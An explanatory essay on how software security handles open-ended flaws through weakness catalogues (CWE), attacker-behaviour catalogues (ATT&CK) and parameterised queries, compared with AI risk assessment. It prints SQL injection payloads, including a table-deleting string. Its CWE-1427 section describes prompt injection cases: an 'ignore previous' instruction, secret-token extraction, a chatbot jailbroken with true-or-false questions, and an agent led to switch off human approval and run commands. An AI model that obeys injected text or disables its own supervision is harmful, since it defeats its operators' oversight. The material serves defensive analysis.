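# Vulnerability classes in software security as a model for managing AI failures that cannot all be listed

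## Why software security never lists every exploit

Software security is the practice of building and maintaining programs so that hostile input cannot make them do what their owners did not intend. Its practitioners face an open failure space, which is a set of possible failures that nobody can list completely in advance. They have therefore focused much of their effort on kinds of flaws and attacks, hoping that one defence will cover many cases, including ones nobody has seen yet. People who assess the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can take on many different tasks, also face an open failure space. How much they can borrow from software security depends on how its method works.

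### Attack, exploit, vulnerability, weakness

People outside software security tend to use "attack", "vulnerability", "weakness" and "exploit" interchangeably. *Twenty Years of CWE*, a 2026 anniversary report from MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains several of the field's reference lists, distinguishes the first three by what they describe. An attack is what an adversary does. A vulnerability is an exploitable condition in a particular product, described by its location and severity. Public vulnerabilities receive an identifier in a list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A weakness is the underlying condition that made the vulnerability possible, a kind of mistake that can occur in any product. MITRE lists weaknesses in CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration). An exploit is the specific input or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability to cause harm. A weakness class is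 a group of vulnerabilities that share a weakness.

CISA and the FBI issued the alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) after a campaign against users of one file transfer application affected thousands of organisations. The campaign was the attack, the flaw in the application was the vulnerability, and the text the attackers sent to it was the exploit. The weakness was the habit of inserting a user's text directly into a database command, which developers of many other products share. MITRE uses "remediation" for dealing with the vulnerability, as a patch to the application does, and "prevention" for a change that stops the same weakness from recurring.

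### A query built by joining text

SQL is the language in which programs address most databases. Imagine a website where each user keeps a private list of items and can search it by name. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for SQL injection, works through a program of this kind. The program builds each query by joining pieces of text: a fixed opening, the user's login name, another fixed piece, and whatever the user typed into the search box. If a user called wiley searches for a lamp, the database receives this:

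```
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'lamp'
```

The quotation marks show the database where a piece of data starts and ends. But nothing in the program stops wiley from typing a quotation mark of his own. Suppose he enters `lamp' OR 'a'='a` in the search box. The query becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark wiley typed closes the item name early, so the database treats the rest of his input as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the query returns a row if it belongs to wiley and is called lamp, or if the letter a equals the letter a. The second condition is true for every row, so wiley sees everyone's items.

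The same gap admits inputs with quite different effects. In `lamp'; DELETE FROM items; --`, the first semicolon ends the original command, a second command empties the table, and the two hyphens turn the leftover quotation mark into a comment, which the database ignores. This works on servers that accept several commands in one batch, but Oracle's database returns an error. On Microsoft's SQL Server, an input can also call a built-in function that runs commands on the underlying machine.

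An ordinary customer can expose the fault too. SQL uses the apostrophe as its quotation mark, so a customer named O'Reilly breaks the query when she enters her name. If the programmer responds by deleting apostrophes, the database stores the wrong name. The underlying fault is that the program joins command and data into one string, whether or not the input is malicious.

### Why a list of bad inputs stays incomplete

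Software cannot block every exploit by rejecting a list of dangerous inputs, because there are too many possible inputs to list. A search box that takes 20 characters from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard accepts about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different strings of full length, and many fields take far longer text. Listing only the harmful strings does not help, because even one vulnerability with one harmful effect can have an unlimited number of exploits. For example, an attacker who wants a condition that is always true can write `'a'='a'`, `'b'='b'`, `1<2`, or any other true comparison.

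Filters that look for dangerous characters work better than those that look for whole strings, though MITRE still describes such denylists as full of loopholes. Attackers can target fields that the query does not enclose in quotation marks, avoid the characters the filter catches, or hide those characters inside stored procedures, which are small programs kept in the database. An allowlist, which accepts only known good values, is much stronger when there are few legitimate values, as with a list of colours, but it gives little protection to a field that must accept free text.

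Flaws also combine. MITRE records in its SQL injection entry that the weakness can result from another one, a variable that the programmer never initialised. Under an old setting of the web language PHP, an outsider could fill such a variable through an ordinary web request, and the text would then reach the query as if it came from inside the program. A reviewer who checked only the search box would miss this. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A list that preceded CWE had about 290 types of flaw, which make 83,810 ordered pairs. Most of those pairs probably can't be exploited, but chains can have more than two links, and finding the exploitable ones requires examining each system.

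Attackers also learn from their failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that detects phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords. If an attacker's first 100 attempts fail, the attacker uses those failures to design the 101st. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent draws from a fixed distribution will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. Error messages can also help attackers, so MITRE advises developers not to reveal the structure of a query in them. A list of past exploits therefore describes what attackers did before they encountered the current defence.

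Past exploits are still useful evidence. In 2008 a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers running many different programs, because their separate vulnerabilities came from the same weakness, SQL injection. GCVE's *CWE-89*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 27,427 records to SQL injection, although the total may count some flaws more than once. So many records of one mistake are a good reason to look for a defence against the mistake itself.

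### A defence that does not depend on the input

For SQL injection that defence exists, and developers call it the parameterised query. Instead of joining text, the program sends the database a command with a marker where the data will go:

```
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?
```

The program supplies the two values separately. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, explains that the developer has to define all the SQL code first and pass in each value later, so the database can tell code from data whatever the user types. If wiley now enters `lamp' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for an item of his with exactly that name and finds none. The apostrophe in O'Reilly causes no trouble either.

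A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command before any value arrives, so no value can alter it. This holds for every possible input, and nobody has to examine the 3.6 × 10³⁹ strings individually. In their alert, CISA and the FBI say that cleaning the input may stop some attacks but is brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass, whereas parameterised queries deal with the whole class.

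The guarantee has limits. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) points out that developers cannot parameterise every part of an SQL query. Table names are the usual example, and programmers have to check those carefully instead. A programmer can also reintroduce the original mistake by assembling a command from text inside a stored procedure and then executing it. The method also addresses only one weakness. If the programmer forgets to restrict a query to the owner's items, it will show every user's items to anyone who requests them, even if it is correctly parameterised.

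A larger limit is that developers have to use parameterised queries for them to work. A class of flaw can therefore remain common for twenty years after a complete technical fix becomes available. MySQL introduced prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries, in 2004. By 2007 security specialists were calling SQL injection an "unforgivable" vulnerability. It was still on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses in 2023, and in 2024 CISA and the FBI were still asking manufacturers to review their code for it.

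### Writing past the end of a buffer

The second example involves a buffer, a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data of a certain size, such as 16 characters for a user's name. The memory next to it holds other data, some of which controls what the program does. This may include the address of the instruction the program should return to when it finishes its current task.

Suppose the program copies a 24-character name into the buffer without checking its length. The first 16 characters fill the buffer and the other 8 overwrite whatever comes next. If that is the return address, the program will go to whatever location those 8 characters represent. An accidental overflow will probably cause a crash, but an attacker who chooses the characters carefully may be able to control what the program does next, and from there may take over the whole machine. As in the SQL case, plain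 data has ended up in a place that controls what the machine does.

Whether this can happen depends a good deal on the programming language. *Countering Code Injection Attacks* attributes the difference to a missing check in typical implementations of C and C++, which do not test whether data written to an array stays within its boundaries. Java does test this, and raises an error instead of performing the write. The check depends only on where the data would go, not on what it contains, so it stops a 24-character name and a carefully prepared exploit in the same way. The error may still halt the program, which is sometimes a serious problem, but the attacker has not gained control of it.

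### The scenarios that a risk model leaves out

Risk assessors meet the same difficulty when they try to put a number on the harm that an AI system might cause. Touzet and colleagues take their basic idea of risk from the analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described it as a set of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence. A risk model estimates these for each scenario and adds up the results. If *f* is how often a chain of events begins, *p* the probability that it runs to the end, and *h* the harm when it does, the total for *n* scenarios is:

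R = f₁p₁h₁ + f₂p₂h₂ + … + fₙpₙhₙ

A risk estimate made by summing scenarios includes only the scenarios that somebody wrote down. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) accept that not every scenario can be modelled, and argue that not every one needs to be. For cyber attacks, they list 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, and keep a small number that they consider representative. For simplicity, they also set to zero the term for causal routes missing from the model, so any real route they overlooked makes the estimate too low. Their selection favours scenarios that have been common in the past. They think this may be justified over the next twelve months, because new kinds of scenario probably make up a small part of the risk. That may be right, but it is itself an estimate of the risk that nobody modelled. Touzet and colleagues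 find that the published sets of AI risk scenarios are not yet comprehensive, since most cover a single domain.

Nuclear engineers use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty in a risk estimate that comes from scenarios the model leaves out. NUREG-1855, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides it into known and unknown kinds. For example, if a power plant's operators know that they have no model of earthquake damage, they can carry out a bounding analysis, in which they assume a pessimistic figure for earthquakes and show that the total risk remains acceptable. They can't do this for risks that nobody has thought of, so the NRC relies on other methods for those, such as safety margins, which leave room for error without specifying its source.

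A parameterised query protects against exploits that no one has imagined, much as a safety margin covers unforeseen conditions. However, it protects against only one named class of weakness, so it doesn't help with classes that nobody has identified. Security teams that work by class don't need to list every exploit, but they still need a complete list of classes. This approach helps a lot if the classes are few, stable and well understood, and much less if new ones keep appearing.

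Software security works by class in five main ways. The first is to catalogue weaknesses, giving each underlying mistake a common name so that developers can look for it across products and stop repeating it. The second is to catalogue the goals and methods of real intruders, as MITRE does in ATT&CK, so that defenders can prepare for a method without knowing which flaw it will use. The third is to reduce the attack surface by closing off entry points, channels and data through which an attacker can affect a system, which puts even undiscovered flaws out of reach. The fourth is exploit mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes a whole category of exploits fail or become harder to carry out. The fifth is removal by construction, which uses a design, language or interface in which a programmer cannot express the weakness. The opposing view is that these methods do not carry over to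 general-purpose AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) lends this view some support, warning that such systems can generate new failure paths that the standard diagrams of event sequences do not capture.

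## The case for cataloguing weaknesses

Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, argues that developers who stop making a recurring mistake also prevent vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug*, he argues that a team that treats each vulnerability as a separate event keeps dealing with alerts and patches for the same mistake, whereas fixing a class of weaknesses can remove whole categories of future vulnerabilities.

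The argument relies on programmers making the same mistakes repeatedly, as many have done by joining text to build database queries. Once a mistake has a name and description, programmers can search for it in code that nobody has attacked and teach new programmers to avoid it. This also helps with software that a company writes only for its own use, whose flaws never receive a CVE identifier. Summers gives no figures for the savings, and a catalogue only prevents flaws if people act on it.

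### Building the list from real flaws

CWE began as a way to compare tools that scan source code for security flaws. In the early 2000s several companies sold such tools, but they had no common terms for the flaws each tool could find, so buyers could not tell which one suited a particular job. In 2005 Martin, Christey and Jarzombek proposed a shared list of flaw types in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*. Vendors could use the list to state what their tools covered, and buyers could check those claims.

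MITRE already had records of nearly 13,000 real vulnerabilities in CVE. Its analysts had sorted them into working categories such as "buffer overflow", which were good enough for keeping the list but too coarse for judging a scanner. Steve Christey, one of CWE's founders, started from the examples, whereas earlier attempts at classification had mostly started from theory or covered a narrow technical area. He grouped vulnerabilities that came from similar mistakes, described each group, and arranged the groups under broader headings. The result was PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers. The 2005 proposal counts over 1,400 examples in it, while MITRE's *History* gives over 1,500. Both list 290 types, which the proposal places under 28 headings.

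PLOVER splits what most people call a buffer overflow into several types, including writing past the end of a buffer, writing before its beginning, reading beyond it, and miscalculating a length. These are different mistakes in the code, and a tool that detects one may miss the others. But a list made from reported vulnerabilities contains only mistakes that somebody has already noticed. Martin and colleagues said their 290 types were not exhaustive.

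The first draft of CWE combined PLOVER with other collections. According to *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007), more than 90 concepts came from CLASP, a guide to secure development, and more than 110 from *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a taxonomy from the security company Fortify. With thirteen other public sources added, the draft listed almost 500 weaknesses. MITRE published it on 15 March 2006 and opened a dedicated website that September. Sixteen organisations, many of them tool vendors, agreed to share their knowledge of weaknesses under non-disclosure agreements, and by December the fifth draft had over 600 entries.

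NIST, the US standards institute, also used the list to organise its tests of scanning tools. It planted known weaknesses in sample programs, sorted them by CWE type, and added similar-looking correct code. If a tool finds the planted flaws without flagging the correct code, a buyer has some evidence that it will find the same types of flaw in a program whose flaws nobody knows.

### One weakness at four levels

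Imagine a web page that works as a calculator. The program takes whatever the visitor types, such as `2 + 3`, and hands it to `eval`, a function that runs a piece of text as code. If a visitor types a command to delete files instead of a sum, the program may run that too. CWE describes this mistake at four levels of detail:

| Level | CWE entry | The mistake, as that level describes it |
|---|---|---|
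| Pillar | CWE-707, improper neutralization | The program does not make data safe before passing it on |
| Class | CWE-74, injection | The data contains special elements that change how the next component reads it |
| Base | CWE-94, code injection | Outside input alters code that the program is putting together |
| Variant | CWE-95, eval injection | Outside input reaches a function such as `eval`, which runs it immediately |

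SQL injection belongs to the same branch, because a quotation mark in a database query is also a special element that changes how the next component reads the data.

MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* defines its levels of abstraction by how many things a description specifies. Pillars are the most abstract. Class entries usually specify one or two of behaviour, property and resource. Base entries specify two or three of behaviour, property, resource, language and technology, which is enough to suggest particular methods of detection and prevention. Variants specify three to five of these and usually apply to one language or technology.

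MITRE discourages analysts from labelling a vulnerability with a high-level entry because the label would not help anyone fix it. A developer told that the calculator suffers from "improper neutralization" doesn't know whether to examine the database queries, the web pages or something else. If the label is "eval injection", the developer can search the code for `eval` and replace it with a routine that only does arithmetic. But a more precise label also covers fewer weaknesses. Removing every call to `eval` does nothing about SQL injection, so developers who prevent one Variant still have to deal with all the others.

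### Views, chains and composites

A tree suits some readers better than others, so MITRE also offers views, which select or arrange the same entries for a particular purpose. Version 1.0, which MITRE released in September 2008, included one view for software developers and another for researchers. There are now also views for hardware designers, for C or Java programmers, and for mistakes made during a product's design.

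Many vulnerabilities need more than one weakness. MITRE uses "chain" for weaknesses that an attacker must reach one after another. For example, one software library uses a large language model to write database queries and display the results as charts. An attacker first slips an instruction into the text that the model receives. The model then produces the attacker's code instead of chart code, and the library runs it. The first weakness lets the attacker influence the model, and the second, code injection, lets the attacker use that influence to control a program.

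In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time. *PLOVER* (Christey, 2006) gives an example involving symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Suppose a program writes temporary data to a file with a predictable name, in a directory that other users can also write to. An attacker can place a link under that name just before the program opens the file, so that the program overwrites whatever the link points to. The attack needs access to the directory, a predictable name and the right timing. Christey observes that removing one factor usually removes the vulnerability or at least limits what an attacker can reach. The defender can therefore correct whichever mistake is easiest to fix, rather than all of them.

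### How MITRE ranks weaknesses

No company can work on hundreds of weaknesses at once, so MITRE publishes a list of the 25 it considers most dangerous. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula. For each weakness, analysts count the vulnerabilities that carry its label and average their severity under CVSS, a standard scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. They then rescale both numbers so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

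Frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

Severity = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

Score = frequency × severity × 100

In an invented example, the rarest weakness in the data has 1 record, the most common has 5,001, and CVSS scores run from 2 to 10. A weakness with 2,001 records and an average severity of 8 has a frequency of 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.4 and a severity of 6 / 8 = 0.75, so its score is 0.4 × 0.75 × 100 = 30.

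A weakness with only 51 records, all with the maximum severity of 10, has a frequency of 50 / 5,000 = 0.01 and a scaled severity of 1, so it scores 1. MITRE intends this because it sees no reason to highlight a mistake that developers seldom make. The ranking is sensible for a company deciding how to train its programmers, but it is a poor guide for anyone worried about rare disasters. The scores are also relative. If the most common weakness grew to 10,001 records, the first weakness would fall from 30 to 15 even though its own vulnerabilities had not changed.

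The 2025 list draws on 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. MITRE (2025) ranked 571 weaknesses, and the published list shows the top 25. A separate list, based on far less data, covers only vulnerabilities in KEV, the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. On that list, the weakness in eleventh place had only four records, and below tenth place a single record can change a rank (MITRE, 2025).

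In 2025 MITRE also changed its method by keeping the labels as analysts had assigned them. In earlier years it replaced each label with its nearest ancestor in a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, and dropped any label that had no ancestor there. This complicates comparisons with earlier years, because a weakness may have moved up or down the list as a result of the new method.

### Mistaking the consequence for the cause

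The makers' case depends on analysts finding the mistake behind a vulnerability, which is difficult. Christey complained in 2006 that people used the same term, such as "buffer overflow", for the mistake, the attacker's action and the result. "Denial of service" describes only a result, since a program may stop responding because of an endless loop, a failed memory allocation or many other faults. He thought analysts had never traced most denial-of-service reports to a cause.

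One of Christey's examples shows how a mistaken diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker place a script in a web page that other people see. A researcher tests for it by entering a script into a form. Characters in the script break a database query, and the database returns an error message that includes the script. The script then runs in the researcher's browser, so the researcher reports cross-site scripting. If the developer fixes only the error message, the script no longer runs, but the program still contains the SQL injection flaw that caused the error. Christey suspected that many reports of cross-site scripting in certain web applications arose this way, though he gave no count.

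Twenty years later, Summers still says that confusing a vulnerability with its underlying weakness is one of the main difficulties for newcomers. He also sees improvement, with fewer abstract labels and more at the Base and Variant levels. Language models help analysts by picking out details in long reports, but they can also label outcomes as causes, and a model trained on poor labels will repeat them faster than people could.

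In MITRE's review of the 2025 data, an automated scan flagged 9,468 records, 24% of the total, for a second look. Some had labels that were too abstract or that analysts commonly misuse, and others disagreed with a tool that guesses the weakness from keywords. MITRE admits that its keyword list is imperfect, and many of the flagged labels may have been right, so the 24% is not an error rate. MITRE asked the 281 organisations that had published the records to check them, and received answers on 2,459 (26%). Its staff examined only a prioritised part of the rest.

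We also can't tell from the answers how often two analysts would agree. To measure that, a researcher would need to have several people label the same vulnerabilities independently and then compare the labels. MITRE's reviewers could see the existing label, which may have influenced them, and MITRE counts confirmations and corrections together.

The review also showed that one organisation, with 1,884 records in the group under review, often gave a vulnerability both a precise label and that label's parent. The formula counts every label, so this double counting raised the scores of the abstract entries until MITRE removed the parent labels.

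Wrong labels do more damage to the rankings than to prevention. A developer who searches a program for `eval` will find the calls even if past vulnerabilities have the wrong labels. But a company that uses the Top 25 to decide where to spend money depends on correct labels, and so does anyone who uses the counts as evidence about risk.

### When entries overlap

Some vulnerabilities also fit several entries equally well. Christey expected this in 2006, and called flaws with several causes "good stress testers" for any classification scheme. PLOVER included an index of examples that were hard to classify. If two analysts choose different entries for the same mistake, both may have a good reason, but the counts for that mistake will be split between them.

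MITRE has tried to deal with this in CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026. *CWE List Version 5.0* contains 956 weaknesses. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the new data format has an "Overlaps" relation, which lets editors link entries that cover some of the same ground when neither is the parent of the other. Editors can also add notes to a link, and the term "Grouping" replaces "Category". MITRE's list of changes shows that the editors also retired some entries, including "insecure temporary file" and "unchecked error condition". A recorded overlap warns an analyst that another label might fit, but the analyst still has to choose one.

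Version 5.0 also changes how MITRE records when a mistake enters a product. Earlier versions had a fixed set of phases, such as design, implementation and installation, which fit AI systems poorly. For example, MITRE had to put a failure to train a model on hostile inputs under "implementation". Editors can now add phases for AI and for hardware. MITRE's test file for the new format, which contains only sample entries, includes a phase called "Prompting".

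### The entries for AI systems

In April 2026 MITRE added a view of weaknesses that matter for AI products. It contained 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses, and 13 of the 17 were ordinary software flaws such as code injection, missing authorization and running with unnecessary privileges. MITRE explains that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from common mistakes in the software around the model. The existing catalogue applies to those mistakes as it does to mistakes in any other program.

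Only four entries in the view are specific to AI. The oldest covers image or sound recognition systems that an attacker can fool by slightly altering the input. Another covers settings that make a generative model produce too many errors. CWE-1426 applies when a product uses text or code from a generative model without properly checking it against the product's security, content or privacy policy.

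CWE-1427 applies when a developer puts outside text into a prompt, the text a model receives, in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's input. The model may then follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction, which is called prompt injection. MITRE files the entry under the Class-level weakness of command injection, so it is related to SQL injection.

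MITRE's *CWE-1427* gives the example of a program that uses a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The user supplies two identifiers, which the program inserts into its prompt. An attacker enters a valid identifier followed by an instruction to ignore everything before it and write a pirate poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes the poem. MITRE's fix is to accept only the letters CWE, a hyphen and a number, which works because the program needs nothing else from the user. This fix would not work for an assistant that summarises emails or answers questions, because it has to accept ordinary language, and an attacker's instructions are also written in ordinary language.

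In a second, harder example, a chatbot that tells jokes has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it to a user who asks. MITRE suggests adding an instruction to refuse such requests, which it claims significantly reduces the risk. It also warns that models do not always respond in the same way, so developers need thorough testing and continuous monitoring to confirm that the chatbot no longer reveals the token. Its last suggestion, to leave the token out of the instructions, is much stronger because the model cannot reveal a token it never received.

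MITRE concedes elsewhere in the entry that "there is often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious language from the rest of the prompt. That is hard to reconcile, when the input is free text, with its rating of cleaning user input as highly effective and separating that input from the developer's instructions as moderately effective. Developers can prevent SQL injection because the database accepts the command and the data separately, but MITRE names no equivalent for a prompt. The entry names and classifies the mistake without giving developers a reliable way to fix it.

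By mid-October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* linked only 19 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427. This low count does not mean prompt injection is rare, since MITRE only added the entry in November 2024 and analysts may instead label such flaws as command injection or code injection. CVE also does not record every time a model follows the wrong instruction, because it is a list of vulnerabilities in products.

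Even among the 19, the labels still depend on what the analyst treats as the cause. One record concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a kit for building AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a shell. A malicious prompt could make the agent change a setting to switch off human approval and then run commands on the machine. An analyst could blame the prompt, as Amazon did, or the design that let the model turn off its own supervision. Fixing the design would work however the attacker worded the prompt.

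In another record, a user got a customer chatbot called Millie to answer forbidden questions by phrasing them as true-or-false tests. That sounds like jailbreaking, or persuading a model to break its restrictions. In its notes on CWE-1427, MITRE warns that jailbreaking may need a different entry, and that the same may be true of instructions hidden in third-party material that the product should not have trusted. MITRE treats "prompt injection" as a name for an attack that can have several causes, and in April 2026 it acknowledged that common attacks on AI systems were still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them.

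## The case for cataloguing what attackers do

Intruders who enter a company's network through an unknown flaw must still find out which machines are there, obtain passwords, reach the machine that holds the data and get the data out. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, describes these steps. Its designers argue that the steps change far less than the flaws do, so defenders can prepare for them without knowing which flaw will be exploited next.

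Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that intruders' short-term goals stay fairly constant and that many groups use the same methods to reach them. Exploits and malware, by contrast, are so numerous that a defender can do little about them as a whole, apart from scanning for known flaws, patching quickly and watching for traces of earlier attacks.

ATT&CK grew out of exercises that MITRE ran on part of its own corporate network. In a research programme that began in 2010, one team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, on the assumption that the intruders had already got in. Both teams needed the same list of attacker behaviours, one to plan its exercises and the other to measure how much it caught. MITRE's first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows. The public version of May 2015 had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

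### Tactics, techniques and procedures

A tactic is a short-term goal, such as moving from one machine to another, which MITRE calls "lateral movement". A technique is a way of achieving that goal, such as logging in through a remote-access service. MITRE added sub-techniques after the 2018 paper. They divide a technique into narrower methods, so logging in through SSH, a common remote-access service, has its own entry. A procedure is exactly what a particular intruder did, such as using a stolen administrator password to log in over SSH from the web server to the payroll server.

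Strom and colleagues chose this level of detail deliberately. A defender might learn from a broad model of an attack's phases that intruders "maintain control", which doesn't suggest any particular defence. A database of exploits is detailed but rarely covers when an intruder would use each one. A technique is specific enough that MITRE can list the logs in which it leaves traces, the settings that might prevent it, and the groups that have used it.

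MITRE released the latest version, Version 20, on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the main list, for company networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and profiles 178 groups. Separate lists cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. Five years earlier, MITRE's *Updates* (2021) gave 14 tactics, 188 techniques and 379 sub-techniques for company networks. The main list therefore grew by 139 techniques and sub-techniques in five years, whereas MITRE's 2025 ranking of weaknesses drew on 39,080 vulnerabilities from a single year.

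That difference supports the designers' case, although it partly reflects how the editors group behaviour. A catalogue grows slowly if its editors treat most new behaviour as a variation on an existing entry. The number of tactics can also change even when intruders have no new goal. In April 2026, for example, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that the editors had split "defense evasion" into two tactics, one for staying hidden and one for damaging the defences.

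### How an entry gets in

ATT&CK's entries should be based on observed use. The editors look for evidence in conference talks, malware samples, social media and published reports on intrusions, and they cite a public source for each technique they attribute to a group. This keeps out attacks that seem clever in theory but that nobody is likely to carry out.

The rule has exceptions because victims never disclose most incidents. Editors may accept circumstantial evidence that intruders are using a technique, or a private report if the technique itself is already public. They may also include a technique with no known criminal use if it was published by a red team, a group that tests a network by attacking it with its owner's permission. Strom and colleagues argue that this is justified because intruders have copied such research before.

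When editors find a candidate, they ask which tactic it serves and whether an existing entry describes something similar. They compare how intruders carry out the two and how defenders could detect and prevent them. If none of these differs much, the candidate becomes a variation on the existing entry.

Process injection is one of two examples that Strom and colleagues work through. An intruder forces a harmless program that is already running to load and execute malicious code. Many groups do this, both to hide and to gain the program's permissions. Related methods usually leave a new file or a changed setting, which gives defenders other chances to notice them. Process injection therefore has its own entry, under two tactics.

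ATT&CK's editors did not give SQL injection its own entry. They made it a detail of a broader technique, "Exploit Public-Facing Application", because intruders use it mainly to break in through a public website and its variations make little difference to how defenders detect or prevent it. A new SQL injection flaw, or a new way of exploiting one, would not require a new entry, and a company that has prepared for what intruders do after breaking into a web server is prepared for both. ATT&CK is much less help to a programmer trying to remove the flaw, and Strom and colleagues refer readers to CWE and similar lists for the specifics.

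### From an incident to a detection rule

Malware inside a network usually needs a way to receive instructions from its owner. Analysts found that one family of malware used the protocol for sending email, but on port 26 instead of the usual one. In ATT&CK's terms, that traffic is a procedure. Elastic, a company that sells detection software, matched it to the technique "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol", which covers sending stolen data out by an unusual route. Elastic also listed it under two tactics, "command and control" and "exfiltration".

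Elastic's analysts then wrote a rule that raises an alert when it matches a computer's network traffic. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
protocol is TCP
AND destination port is 26
```

The alert includes the technique's name, so whoever receives it has some idea of what the intruder may be trying to do. Some legitimate mail servers also use port 26, to avoid clashing with other mail software, so a person has to check each alert. MITRE now gives more help with turning a technique into a rule. In October 2025 it added "detection strategies", which ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) defines as high-level approaches, and "analytics", which give the detection logic for a particular platform. Version 20 has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks.

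Elastic's rule works whichever flaw let the malware in, which is the advantage ATT&CK's designers claim for cataloguing behaviour. But if the malware's author switches to port 27, the rule no longer matches, even though the technique is the same.

### What coverage measures

Many companies judge security products by their ATT&CK "coverage", the share of ATT&CK techniques for which a product has at least one detection rule. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2024) examines how useful this measure is. The paper cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate their security products, and it identifies 19 vendors that mentioned ATT&CK in their advertising.

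In October 2022, the University of Illinois researchers collected the rules of three commercial products that monitor a company's computers for signs of intrusion. At the time, ATT&CK listed 191 techniques for company networks.

| Product | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by rules rated high-risk or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
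| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column matters because analysts with too many alerts tend to deal with the high-risk ones first. A fourth set of rules, which volunteers write for a project called Sigma, covered 79% of techniques, but Virkud and colleagues reported it separately because such rules may not all go through the same quality checks.

None of the commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers judged that the available detection methods for 21 of these did not work well, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Others happen outside the computers the products monitor, such as when an intruder studies a company's staff on social media. A vendor could raise its coverage by writing poor rules for such techniques, but its customers would be worse off.

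The researchers also compared the technique labels that the products gave to the same threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group. They found 37 threats named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared a label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a criminal group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its activity. Disagreement is harder to excuse when two rules detect almost the same action. Elastic and Splunk both have a rule for suspicious use of `nslookup`, a Windows tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic files its rule under command and control, while Splunk files its rule under exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would conclude that the intruder was trying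 to control the machine, while an analyst using Splunk would suspect data theft.

Even perfect labels would not make coverage a good measure of security. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which intruders run malicious code through a trusted program. In each of the three products, between 10% and 13% of techniques had only one rule. A technique counts as covered in either case, although a single rule may miss many variants. Virkud and colleagues point out that rules detect procedures, and that one technique may have an unlimited number of them. ATT&CK was supposed to make an open-ended set of failures manageable, but the set therefore remains open-ended at the level of procedures.

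MITRE's guidelines warn users not to treat ATT&CK's techniques as a checklist to complete, and not to assume that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough. When Virkud and colleagues shared their results with MITRE's staff, the staff agreed that evaluators should look at how a product detects an attack instead of relying on coverage. They also said that ATT&CK is not a complete list of attacks, since a new method has to be verified before it can appear. One staff member thought that differences in labelling might even be good. Virkud and colleagues largely accept this defence and put most of the blame on how the industry uses ATT&CK. A firm that assesses cyber risk told them that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

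The 2018 design paper weakens MITRE's reply. In it, Strom and colleagues suggest using ATT&CK to compare the coverage of similar products before buying one. They also suggest using it to find gaps in a company's defences, which is easier to justify. A defender who finds a technique with no rule knows where to look next, but having one rule for a technique gives little assurance.

### Attacks on AI systems

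MITRE applies the same approach to AI in a separate catalogue called ATLAS. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI, such as corrupting a model's training data or altering an image so that a model misclassifies it.

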